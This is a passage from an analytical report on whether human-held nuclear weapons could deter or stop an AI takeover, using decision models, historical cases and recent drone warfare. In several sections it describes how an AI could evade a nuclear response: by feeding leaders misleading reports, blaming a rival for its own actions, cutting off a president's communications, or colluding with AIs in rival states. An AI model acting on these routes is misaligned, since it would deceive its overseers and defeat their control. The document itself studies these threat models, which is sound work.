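With these numbers, the leader would act only if s × p were more than 0.4. If nuclear use had an 80% chance of working, the leader would act once a full takeover seemed more than 50% likely. If it had only a 40% chance of working, the leader would not act even if certain that the takeover would succeed.

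Foresight may therefore fail too, because p and s are likely to move in opposite directions. Early on, a strike might work, but there is little evidence of a takeover. By the time the evidence is strong, the AI has spread to more places and a strike is less likely to stop it. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Step | Chance of full takeover (p) | Chance that nuclear use stops it (s) | Expected benefit of acting (s × p × L) | Cost of acting (K) |
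|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 | 40 |

This leader never finds a good moment to act, but better information could change that. If the leader had known at the third step that the chance of a takeover was 0.7, the expected benefit would have been 49, and using nuclear weapons would have seemed worthwhile.

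The calculation also shows that a leader who can make small threats, as in Fearon's bidding, has a much better answer to small steps than one who can only launch, provided that the opponent fears nuclear war. Suppose that an alert carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, which makes its expected loss 4. If the alert could prevent a step that would cause a loss of 33, it would be worth trying whenever its chance of success was above about 12%.

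Among other simplifications, the model treats L, the loss from a takeover, as known. But people who are getting richer and safer under AI management may not think they are losing anything. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, people live very well until shortly before the end. A leader who put the loss at 30 would never accept harm of 40 to prevent it, however strong the evidence of a takeover was.

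### Preventive attack by a rival

A foreign government may be less patient than the leader in this example. If it sees a rival building AI that could neutralize its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a rational government might strike data centers and chip plants with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the other side would rather lose its lead in AI than fight a full nuclear war. They see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of such an attack: its rivals fail to understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they can still win.

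Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI program. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing some data centers might not end the program. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

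Whether a country would attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on what its leaders expect. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, by removing the Communist Party or ending China's status as a great power. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that such beliefs matter more than the true rate of progress. He also thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans go first and then follow closely behind. A country could also steal the AI instead of bombing it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies cannot currently keep their models safe from the best-equipped foreign spies. Theft would make an attack less necessary, but it would also put a dangerous AI in a second country.

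A preventive attack is a more plausible response to one large, recognizable project than to a gradual takeover. A rival could see new robot factories from space, but they would look like economic growth, and it would probably be building its own. The rival also might not know or care whether humans or an AI controlled the factories.

Nuclear weapons also discourage preventive attacks. China hesitates to bomb an American data center because the United States could retaliate, and China would have the same reason to hesitate if an AI had secretly taken control of the data center. Human-held nuclear weapons could therefore protect an AI's hardware from the only people willing to destroy it.

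### An AI inside one country

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as an independent threat, and his argument fits that case poorly. His auction has two sides, each with cities that the other can destroy. If an AI gains control of a country from within, the AI's computers and factories are located among the people the government wants to protect. A nuclear strike ordered by the president on data centers in Virginia would kill many Americans, and copies of the AI might survive elsewhere.

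A nuclear strike would also rarely be the best option. As long as humans controlled the power lines and the air force, they could switch off a data center or bomb it with ordinary weapons. If they had lost control of both, the AI would probably also control the supplies, roads and communications that nuclear bases depend on. A nuclear strike makes most sense between these two cases, when conventional forces no longer obey human orders but missile crews can still carry them out.

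The veto might be stronger if the government aimed its weapons at something the AI could not replace. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a modern chip plant takes years to build, so an AI that needed new chips would have to take a threat against those plants seriously. But the threat would also alarm everyone else who needs chips, and both the United States and China care about Taiwan. The threat would lose force as the AI built its own plants.

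In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways to counter an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. One is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to try to disable the AI without hitting its data centers directly. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of air molecules, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. The other two options are to shut down the whole internet and to send a specialized AI after the rogue one.

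Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All of them could cause catastrophic collateral damage, and there was a danger of nuclear retaliation. The pulse, for example, would cut power to hospitals and water pumps as well as to the AI, and its effects would cross borders. A foreign government that saw a nuclear explosion overhead and lost its power grid might reasonably think it was under attack. In the terms of the worked example, this strike has a high K and a low s.

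### A leader who depends on AI for information

Human control of nuclear weapons does little to stop a takeover if the people in control do not know what is happening. A president might learn about the economy, the armed forces and foreign threats mostly through AI-written reports. An AI could then avoid a nuclear response without seizing the missiles, by keeping the president's estimate of the risk of a takeover low or by blaming a foreign rival for its own actions.

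Fearon suggests isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks, then asks what would happen if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them. He says he does not know what could be done, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He reasonably regards near-universal mind control as fanciful, but a gradual takeover requires much less. In *AI 2027*, officials trust Agent-5 without being brainwashed, because its advice is usually excellent.

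Automation bias would make this easier, and the Arms Control Association notes that AI systems can sound confident even when wrong. Training may reduce this bias, as it seems to have done for the West Point cadets. In a slow takeover, a government could also spend months comparing an AI's reports with those of inspectors, journalists and foreign intelligence services, whereas Petrov had minutes to question a satellite reading.

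Such checks work only if some sources are independent of the AI, as early-warning radar is independent of the infrared satellites. A government that wanted similar protection would need people who could visit factories and bases, count what was there and report to the president without using the same AI. That would cost money and seem wasteful every year the AI's reports proved accurate.

### AIs in rival states acting together

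Human control of nuclear weapons is least likely to stop a takeover if the AIs of rival states cooperate, as they do in *AI 2027*. Each government's nuclear weapons may deter the other perfectly, but both AIs can still recommend more automated factories and drones, each citing the other country's build-up as the reason. Neither government sees its rival pull ahead, so neither has a motive for a preventive attack.

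A leader who discovered the plot would have no one it made sense to threaten. A strike on the other country's data centers would start a war with its human government, which might also be a victim of the plot. The two leaders would do better to act together, but they would have to trust each other more than they trusted their own AI advisers, and they might have to communicate over networks that the AIs could read.

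Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that Washington and Beijing would each rather see the other keep control of its AI than lose it completely. The two governments would therefore have a good reason to agree in advance to warn each other of any sign that their AIs were cooperating. A third nuclear power that used different AI systems, or fewer of them, might also notice the problem and refuse to go along.

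This argument, like Karnofsky's, makes the strong assumption that the AIs would cooperate. Two AIs built by rival companies might have incompatible goals, and either could gain by exposing the other. But if they did cooperate, nuclear deterrence would offer little protection, because it would be aimed at someone other than the AIs.

### What an AI would gain from nuclear war

An AI might also have little use for nuclear war. In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's working hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

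The study found that nuclear war did not overturn the hypothesis. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the world's warheads to kill everyone directly, and the study judged that some would probably survive the fallout and colder climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team considered pandemics a greater extinction risk. However, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, the study raises the possibility that an attacker might combine methods. For example, nuclear war could destroy the hospitals and governments that would otherwise contain a pathogen.

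Extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover, since an AI could rule without killing everyone. Nuclear war would be a poor way to take over. It would wreck the industry the AI needs, and the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions would damage the electronics it runs on. The war would also kill the technicians who repair those electronics, along with other workers on whom the AI's supply chain might still depend.

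An AI with a self-sufficient robot economy would no longer need human technicians, but it would still need its machines, which nuclear weapons could destroy. This may be why Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* uses a biological weapon, which kills people without damaging factories. An AI that wanted only to destroy, or that expected humans to switch it off within hours, might accept the loss of its machines.

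An AI that did not want a nuclear war could still want control of nuclear weapons. A few missiles might deter humans from attacking its data centers, and its opponents could no longer use any missiles it held. But seizing them would be sudden and unmistakable, and could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent. An AI that was already gaining power through contracts and factories would have good reason not to seize them.

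## What history shows about power without nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have lost wars and territory without using their nuclear weapons, and one of them, the Soviet Union, ceased to exist. These cases help test whether human-held nuclear weapons could stop an AI takeover. But no nuclear power has yet lost to an enemy that was about to destroy or rule its whole society, which is when a nuclear response would be most credible.

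### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which by then probably had a small, undeclared nuclear arsenal. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt mainly wanted to hold a strip of Sinai and force negotiations. Israel's nuclear weapons did not deter the attack. They may have helped limit it, though Egypt's army also had reason to stop early because its air defenses did not reach far beyond the canal.

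The first days of the 1973 war went so badly that some Israeli leaders feared for the country's survival. A former adviser to a cabinet minister later recalled that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration on the second day and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel then recovered with conventional forces. If the adviser remembered correctly, a government that only feared losing its society began discussing nuclear weapons within about a day.

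Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. The islands had about 1,800 residents and were 8,000 miles from London. Argentina's rulers evidently did not expect a nuclear response over such a small, distant territory. Britain retook the islands in June with ships, aircraft and infantry.

In Vietnam, the United States lost more than 58,000 troops fighting an enemy without nuclear weapons. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam for concessions. North Vietnam made none, and it conquered the South in 1975. The United States lost an ally, but the defeat put no American city in danger. In the terms of Fearon's auction, North Vietnam cared more about the prize. Humans resisting an AI takeover would be in North Vietnam's position, so the American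 defeat is a poor guide to how much risk those humans would accept.

Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region in August 2024 comes closer, because it took place on a nuclear power's own soil. Ukrainian troops captured more than 1,000 square kilometers, less than 0.01% of Russia. It was the first Russian territory a foreign army had occupied since the Second World War. Russian doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. In November Putin relaxed this to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although Ukraine still held part of Kursk. Russia recovered nearly all the land by the following spring, with help from North Korean troops.

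### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. Over four days, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles and probably sent waves of drones. Pakistan also appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) puts the death toll below 200 and finds fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

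Both governments held back. India's first strikes avoided military targets, and neither army tried to seize territory permanently. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the way such crises end to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force a humiliating defeat on the other or use nuclear weapons. That trust has limits. Before the heaviest fighting, American officials received still-undisclosed intelligence alarming enough for Vice President JD Vance to call India's prime minister.

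The crises as a series resemble a gradual takeover more than any single crisis does. In 2016 India announced a raid across the line that divides Kashmir. In 2019 it bombed a site beyond the international border, which it had not done since 1971. In 2025 it hit targets in two cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and then attacked air defenses near Lahore. Each time, India used force in a way it had previously avoided, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. This resembles Schelling's salami tactics, except that every step was a public act of violence by a known enemy, and Pakistan hit back in 2019 and 2025.

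In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear program, listed four situations in which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons: India takes a large part of its territory, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilizes it politically or causes large-scale internal subversion. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, read the list as an attempt to reassure foreigners that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances. They find no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing for nuclear use in any of the five crises they study. Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan, and their account is sympathetic to its conduct.

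Kidwai's fourth situation is unusual because it covers a loss of control without an invasion. A Pakistani government could treat a takeover by Indian-made AI as internal subversion, but it would first have to decide that subversion was under way and that India was responsible.

The economic red line shows how hard such a rule is to enforce against a slow process. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that guarantees Pakistan most of its river water. Pakistan replied that it would consider any diversion of the water an act of war. But India would need years to build the dams and canals for a large diversion, and no single day of construction would cut off the supply.

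### What the attackers did not attempt

In all five wars, the nuclear-armed side could have survived losing the territory or ally at stake. Israel's leaders briefly feared that their country would be destroyed, but Sadat was not trying to conquer it. Restraint in a war over an island or a border district is weak evidence of what a government would do if it were about to fall.

The attackers also chose their aims knowing or suspecting that their opponents had nuclear weapons. In the 2001–02 crisis, India mobilized nearly 800,000 troops and threatened Pakistan with war, but did not invade. American pressure was one reason, and Pakistan's nuclear weapons were probably another. If nuclear weapons prevent wars of conquest, there will be no such wars to study, and the smaller wars that happen will make the weapons look less useful than they are.

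Most of these governments also had another way to respond. Israel, Britain and Russia used ordinary forces to recover what they had lost, and the United States could withdraw. A government that had lost control of its drones and factories might have neither option.

These wars therefore give almost no reason to think that humans would accept open conquest by an AI-run army without using nuclear weapons. They are better evidence about the early and middle stages of a gradual takeover. A government that had lost control of a port or some of its drones would be in roughly Britain's position in April 1982, and would probably look for a conventional response. If it waited until its survival was clearly at stake, none of these cases would apply.

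### Nuclear threats as tools of compellence

By the time a government recognized a gradual takeover, it might need to make someone give back factories or weapons. This is called compellence, and it is usually harder than deterrence. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. Their data cover 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one state demanded something from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demands without major fighting.

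Military threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 10 times, or about 20% of the time, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book on the subject. States without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time. Even when their targets had no nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 16% of cases. The figures for nuclear-armed states cover all their military threats, including those that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

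Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize the disputed object by force and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons can destroy a province but cannot occupy it, and using them would bring worldwide condemnation and perhaps retaliation. A large force of drones and robots could seize things, and its owner would lose only machines. If the theory is right, an AI with such a force might compel humans more easily than humans with nuclear missiles could compel the AI.

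Matthew Kroenig's conclusion seems to conflict with theirs. Using a different dataset of international crises, he found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to get its way. He defends the finding on the political science blog Duck of Minerva and notes there that the two studies measure different things. He compares the sizes of rival arsenals, so his result is of limited use for a contest in which only one side has nuclear weapons.

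A second post on Duck of Minerva points out that success rates do not measure bargaining power. Suppose strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and targets accept half of each group's demands. The success rates are equal, but strong states gain 45% on average and weak states 15%. Nuclear-armed states may likewise fail often because they ask for more. This weakens the claim that nuclear weapons give no advantage in bargaining. It does not much improve the prospects of a government trying to reverse a takeover, because that government would be making nearly the largest demand possible.

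Kyle Beardsley adds two objections in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book. Ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear and non-nuclear states differ in more than their arsenals. Some results may also depend on arbitrary choices about which state to label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but the Soviet Union had changed the status quo by sending them.

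In the newest criticism, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that states that knowingly enter a crisis have already taken the other side's nuclear weapons into account, and those that expect to lose stay out. The remaining opponents are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. A large nuclear advantage should help more when the threat surprises a target that could not avoid the crisis. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

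This distinction is useful for thinking about a takeover. An AI that had planned one for years would have considered the possibility of a nuclear threat and gone ahead only if it expected to withstand it. Companies that had drifted into controlling a country's economy might never have considered such a threat, and one could shock them into giving something back. However, all 210 cases are threats by one state against another, and none involves a government threatening an opponent inside the government's own cities.

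### The coup attempt of August 1991

The Soviet coup attempt provides better evidence about losing control from within. In August 1991, President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. He was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give the Soviet republics more power. Hard-line officials, including the head of the KGB and the defense minister, wanted to stop him from signing it. On 18 August they sent a delegation to demand that he hand over power, and when he refused, they confined him to his residence.

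Three people had terminals for authorizing a nuclear launch: Gorbachev, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Officers kept Gorbachev's terminal, a briefcase known as Cheget, in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his house. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the officers' testimony to prosecutors. At 4:32 in the afternoon, the KGB, which ran the president's communications, cut the officers' links to him and to Moscow. A general who had come with the delegation told the officer in charge that this was how it should be and that Gorbachev knew about it. The next day the officers flew to Moscow on orders from the General Staff, taking the briefcase with its memory erased.

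The plotters had removed the president from the launch chain without going near a missile.

It is less clear who could have launched nuclear weapons during the next three days. The colonel in charge of the briefcase system testified that the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that Russia's chief prosecutor, however, concluded that the briefcase was not essential and that the top generals of the army and KGB controlled the weapons. Moiseyev said he had changed the codes so that none of the three briefcases would work. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow also switched off the two remaining terminals, and the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any orders from the plotters.

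Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between authorizing a launch and being physically able to carry one out. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) considers it almost certain that a Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. In peacetime the missile systems could not carry out an order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command. In all the accounts, Gorbachev was cut off. Vice President Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters named acting president, seems never to have received a briefcase.

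The coup collapsed on 21 August, after crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, Boris Yeltsin led the resistance and the army would not storm the building. Nuclear weapons helped nobody, because Gorbachev could not have used them to get out of his house and the plotters could not have used them against a crowd in Moscow. In early September, Gorbachev told the US senator Sam Nunn that he had "absolutely" kept control of the weapons during the coup.

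The coup plotters would not have broken a pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control, since the only doubt was which humans had control. The coup was short, and its leaders were disorganized and unpopular. An AI that already ran a president's communications could cut them off, as the KGB did.

### The end of the Soviet Union

The Soviet state lasted only four months after the coup. The National Security Archive (2021) has published records of its last meetings. Several republics refused to take part in the annual military draft. Yeltsin announced that Russia would reform its economy alone, and cut funding for most central institutions, including 90% of the Foreign Ministry's budget. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December. A week later, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge and signed an agreement to dissolve the union. Yeltsin told President George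 H. W. Bush about the agreement before Gorbachev heard of it.

Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and the briefcase passed to Yeltsin. According to Time's *Where Is the Football*, Yeltsin could use his launch equipment only together with the defense minister's. More than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons were then outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Thousands of smaller weapons had been spread across the republics, and Podvig finds it remarkable that the military brought them back to Russia, apparently without incident, while the country was breaking up. The people who guarded and operated the weapons largely kept to their routines as the government collapsed.

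Of all these cases, the Soviet collapse is the most like a gradual takeover. The Soviet Union lost its tax revenue, its conscripts and finally its legal existence, mostly through votes, budget decisions and signed agreements. Its nuclear weapons were useless against any of this because the people doing it were Soviet citizens in Soviet cities.

The stakes were very different from those of an AI takeover, however, because other humans took over and most people expected to go on living in the same homes under a new flag. Almost all the Communist Party leaders of the republics became heads of independent countries, so they had good reason to cooperate. Gorbachev lost his office but was not killed. The case shows that a nuclear-armed state can disappear without a nuclear war when those in charge find the outcome bearable. Leaders would probably behave differently if they expected everyone to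 die. But people might also find a gradual AI takeover bearable, as they do for a while in *AI 2027*.

Other nuclear states have gone through violent politics too. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) describes a French nuclear test in Algeria during an attempted coup there, and a Russian crowd that tried to rush a plane loaded with nuclear weapons as the Soviet empire collapsed. It also notes that Pakistan's army has routinely pushed aside civilian governments. The army did so in 1999, a year after the country's nuclear tests. These episodes were dangerous because someone might have stolen or misused a weapon, but Pakistan's army took power with ordinary soldiers.

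### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

None of these cases shows whether a small group could conquer a much larger society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, looked for evidence in the conquests of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

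Kokotajlo argues that better weapons cannot fully explain these victories. The conquerors also had more experience than their opponents of this kind of expedition. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, and Pizarro could copy him against the Incas, who did not expect it. The Spaniards arrived in Peru just after a civil war. They were also good at finding allies, and by one estimate local people made up 98% of Cortés's army. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need astonishing new technology to take over. People who followed AI advisers could defeat people who did not, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers.

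Critics reply that disease explains much of the success of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before its final siege, and an epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war. A society that has lost most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its power could fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. For a time he accepted that his conclusion might apply only in periods of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading more history. However, Afonso succeeded because ocean trade followed the monsoon winds on a predictable schedule, so a fleet with strong ships and guns could control it from a few ports. The Portuguese did not rule the large states inland.

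Another objection is that Cortés faced divided opponents. His allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, had their own reasons to destroy Aztec power and did most of the fighting, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. But this makes the case more relevant to an AI takeover in which humans do much of the work, since the Tlaxcalans presumably thought they were using the Spaniards.

The East India Company may be a closer parallel, because it was a business. At Plassey in 1757, its small army defeated the ruler of Bengal after Robert Clive had secretly won over the ruler's commander. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and over the following decades came to govern much of India. Japan is a counterexample, because it stayed independent despite being far behind in military technology when American warships arrived in 1853. Its leaders had time to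 study the foreigners and copy their weapons and industry.

None of the defeated rulers could strike back at the conquerors' home country. If the Aztecs had been able to destroy Seville, the Spanish crown might have treated them more carefully. So although these conquests show that a small force can sometimes win without being stronger than everyone else combined, they cannot show whether nuclear weapons would stop a takeover.

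Pizarro took the Inca emperor Atahualpa hostage and held him for about eight months, during which Atahualpa kept giving orders and his subjects kept obeying them. The Inca armies in the field were far larger than Pizarro's force, but they did not attack while their ruler was a prisoner. Pizarro's method would still matter to a nuclear-armed state, because the authority to order a launch can also belong to one person, as it does in the United States.

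## What drones and military AI have done in recent wars

Unlike the men in Pizarro's small force, drones cannot refuse orders or go home. In Ukraine they now do much of the fighting that infantry and artillery used to do. The wars of 2025 and 2026 offer evidence of how much force governments will let software control, and how much human work that force still needs.

### Drones on the Ukrainian front

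In late 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones in a year, and many people doubted it. In July 2026, he put production at 10 million a year and gave a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). By early October 2026, the defense ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures cover only one agency's purchases, though *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) presents them as growth in production.

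Russian output is harder to establish. Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimated that Russia was building about 400 long-range attack drones of the Iranian Shahed type every day. Zelensky said in September that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained Russia's internal production plans for 2027. According to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026), the plans allocate $12 billion to jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. That figure relies on Ukraine's account of secret Russian documents.

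Ukraine's defense ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The count for each full month was between about 26,000 and 34,000. The ministry says that DELTA, the army's battlefield software, holds a video of every strike and that Brave1, a state-backed defense technology organization, checked them all. Few wartime statistics are this well documented, but a video may show an explosion next to a soldier without showing how badly it hurt him, and the same soldier may appear in two videos. Ukrainian units also have an incentive to claim more hits, because they earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on new equipment.

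Estimates of drones' role in the war in Ukraine depend on what people count. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said in September 2026 that drones carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026). That figure covers strikes rather than casualties, and drone strikes are much easier to film than artillery fire. In early 2025, the Ukrainian lawmaker Roman Kostenko attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Around then, researchers at RUSI, a British defense institute, credited small drones with 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Drones account for most of the strikes or losses in all three estimates, but no neutral body has made its own count.

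These results take a very large number of drones. At 10 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 8 million drones in the period that the ministry's casualty count covers, or roughly 27 for each Russian casualty. This ratio is a rough measure of the production behind the results, not a hit rate, because many of the drones scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles.

### Jamming and AI guidance

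Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which lets the pilot watch video from the drone's camera and steer it into the target. A jammer near the target can drown out the signal, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely to jamming and other electronic interference. In 2025, RUSI found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets.

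AI guidance steers a drone through the last few hundred meters of its flight, when its link to the pilot is weakest. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows the image and steers without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to fewer than two. The comparison did not come from a controlled trial, and skilled crews may have received the software first, so the true gain could be smaller. Russia has similar equipment. Its Lancet munition uses an Nvidia computing module to track targets, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

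Armies can also counter jamming without handing decisions to AI. Russian and Ukrainian crews have had success with drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, often for 10 kilometers or more. A jammer cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact, though the cable adds weight and can snag.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes software that has let groups of Ukrainian drones coordinate their strikes with limited human oversight for much of a year, the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. Users reportedly send in a few drones at a time. People define the target area, and the drones coordinate when each will strike. A RUSI researcher pointed out that this falls well short of hundreds of drones moving together autonomously. One Ukrainian unit said the software let three people run an operation that would otherwise take nine.

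### The attack on Russia's bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, drones flew out of trucks parked near several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had spent about 18 months on the operation, which it called Spiderweb. Its agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Truck drivers, who apparently didn't know what was inside, drove the cabins close to the bases, where the roofs opened by remote control.

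Pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that when a drone lost its signal, AI software kept it on a planned route to the aircraft. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 planes, while American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Even the lower figure was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that were the main targets.

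Ukraine attacked both types because they had been firing conventional missiles at its cities. Both can also carry nuclear weapons, and the Tu-95 belongs to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Spiderweb was a conventional attack on part of a nuclear arsenal by a country without nuclear weapons, and it broke no pledge about nuclear launch. Russia could have cited its revised 2024 doctrine to justify a nuclear response, because the doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate.

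Russia did not use nuclear weapons or announce a nuclear alert. Its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners. Putin told Trump he would have to respond, and on the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine. It also moved bombers to more distant bases.

Russia's restraint is weak evidence that a nuclear power would tolerate an attempt to disarm it, because Russia could still have destroyed any attacker. Most of its deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not attack. The operation does show that cheap weapons can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft at their bases, but it required agents, drivers, pilots and a year and a half of planning. A later attacker with more automation might need fewer people, but submarines at sea would remain much harder to reach than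 bombers parked in the open.

### AI in target selection

Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel attacked Iran, partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. Israeli officials told the Associated Press that they had used AI to sort through intelligence and help find targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 had reported that an AI system the Israeli military used in Gaza, called Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and described it as a database that helped analysts.

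The United States used AI on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. US forces reported hitting about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though planners had prepared many of the strikes in advance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, said that AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Scharre (2026), a military technology analyst, called the conflict America's first taste of a new era, because cheap drones and AI let a weaker country threaten forces far behind the front.

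In a US Army exercise in 2025, officers gave final approval to AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds, according to Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries*. The magazine is enthusiastic about the technology, and an exercise lacks the confusion of war. Thirty seconds is enough time to look at a target and a recommendation, but not to examine the evidence behind them. A president with less than 10 minutes to decide on a nuclear launch would have a similar difficulty, but a targeting officer may face it hundreds of times a week.

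The table compares what people still decide in several systems now in use.

| System | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small attack drone | Keeps the drone stable | Route, target and moment of impact |
| Drone with AI guidance | Follows a selected target in the last stretch | Which target to attack |
| Ukrainian swarm software | Divides a strike among several drones | Target area and whether to attack |
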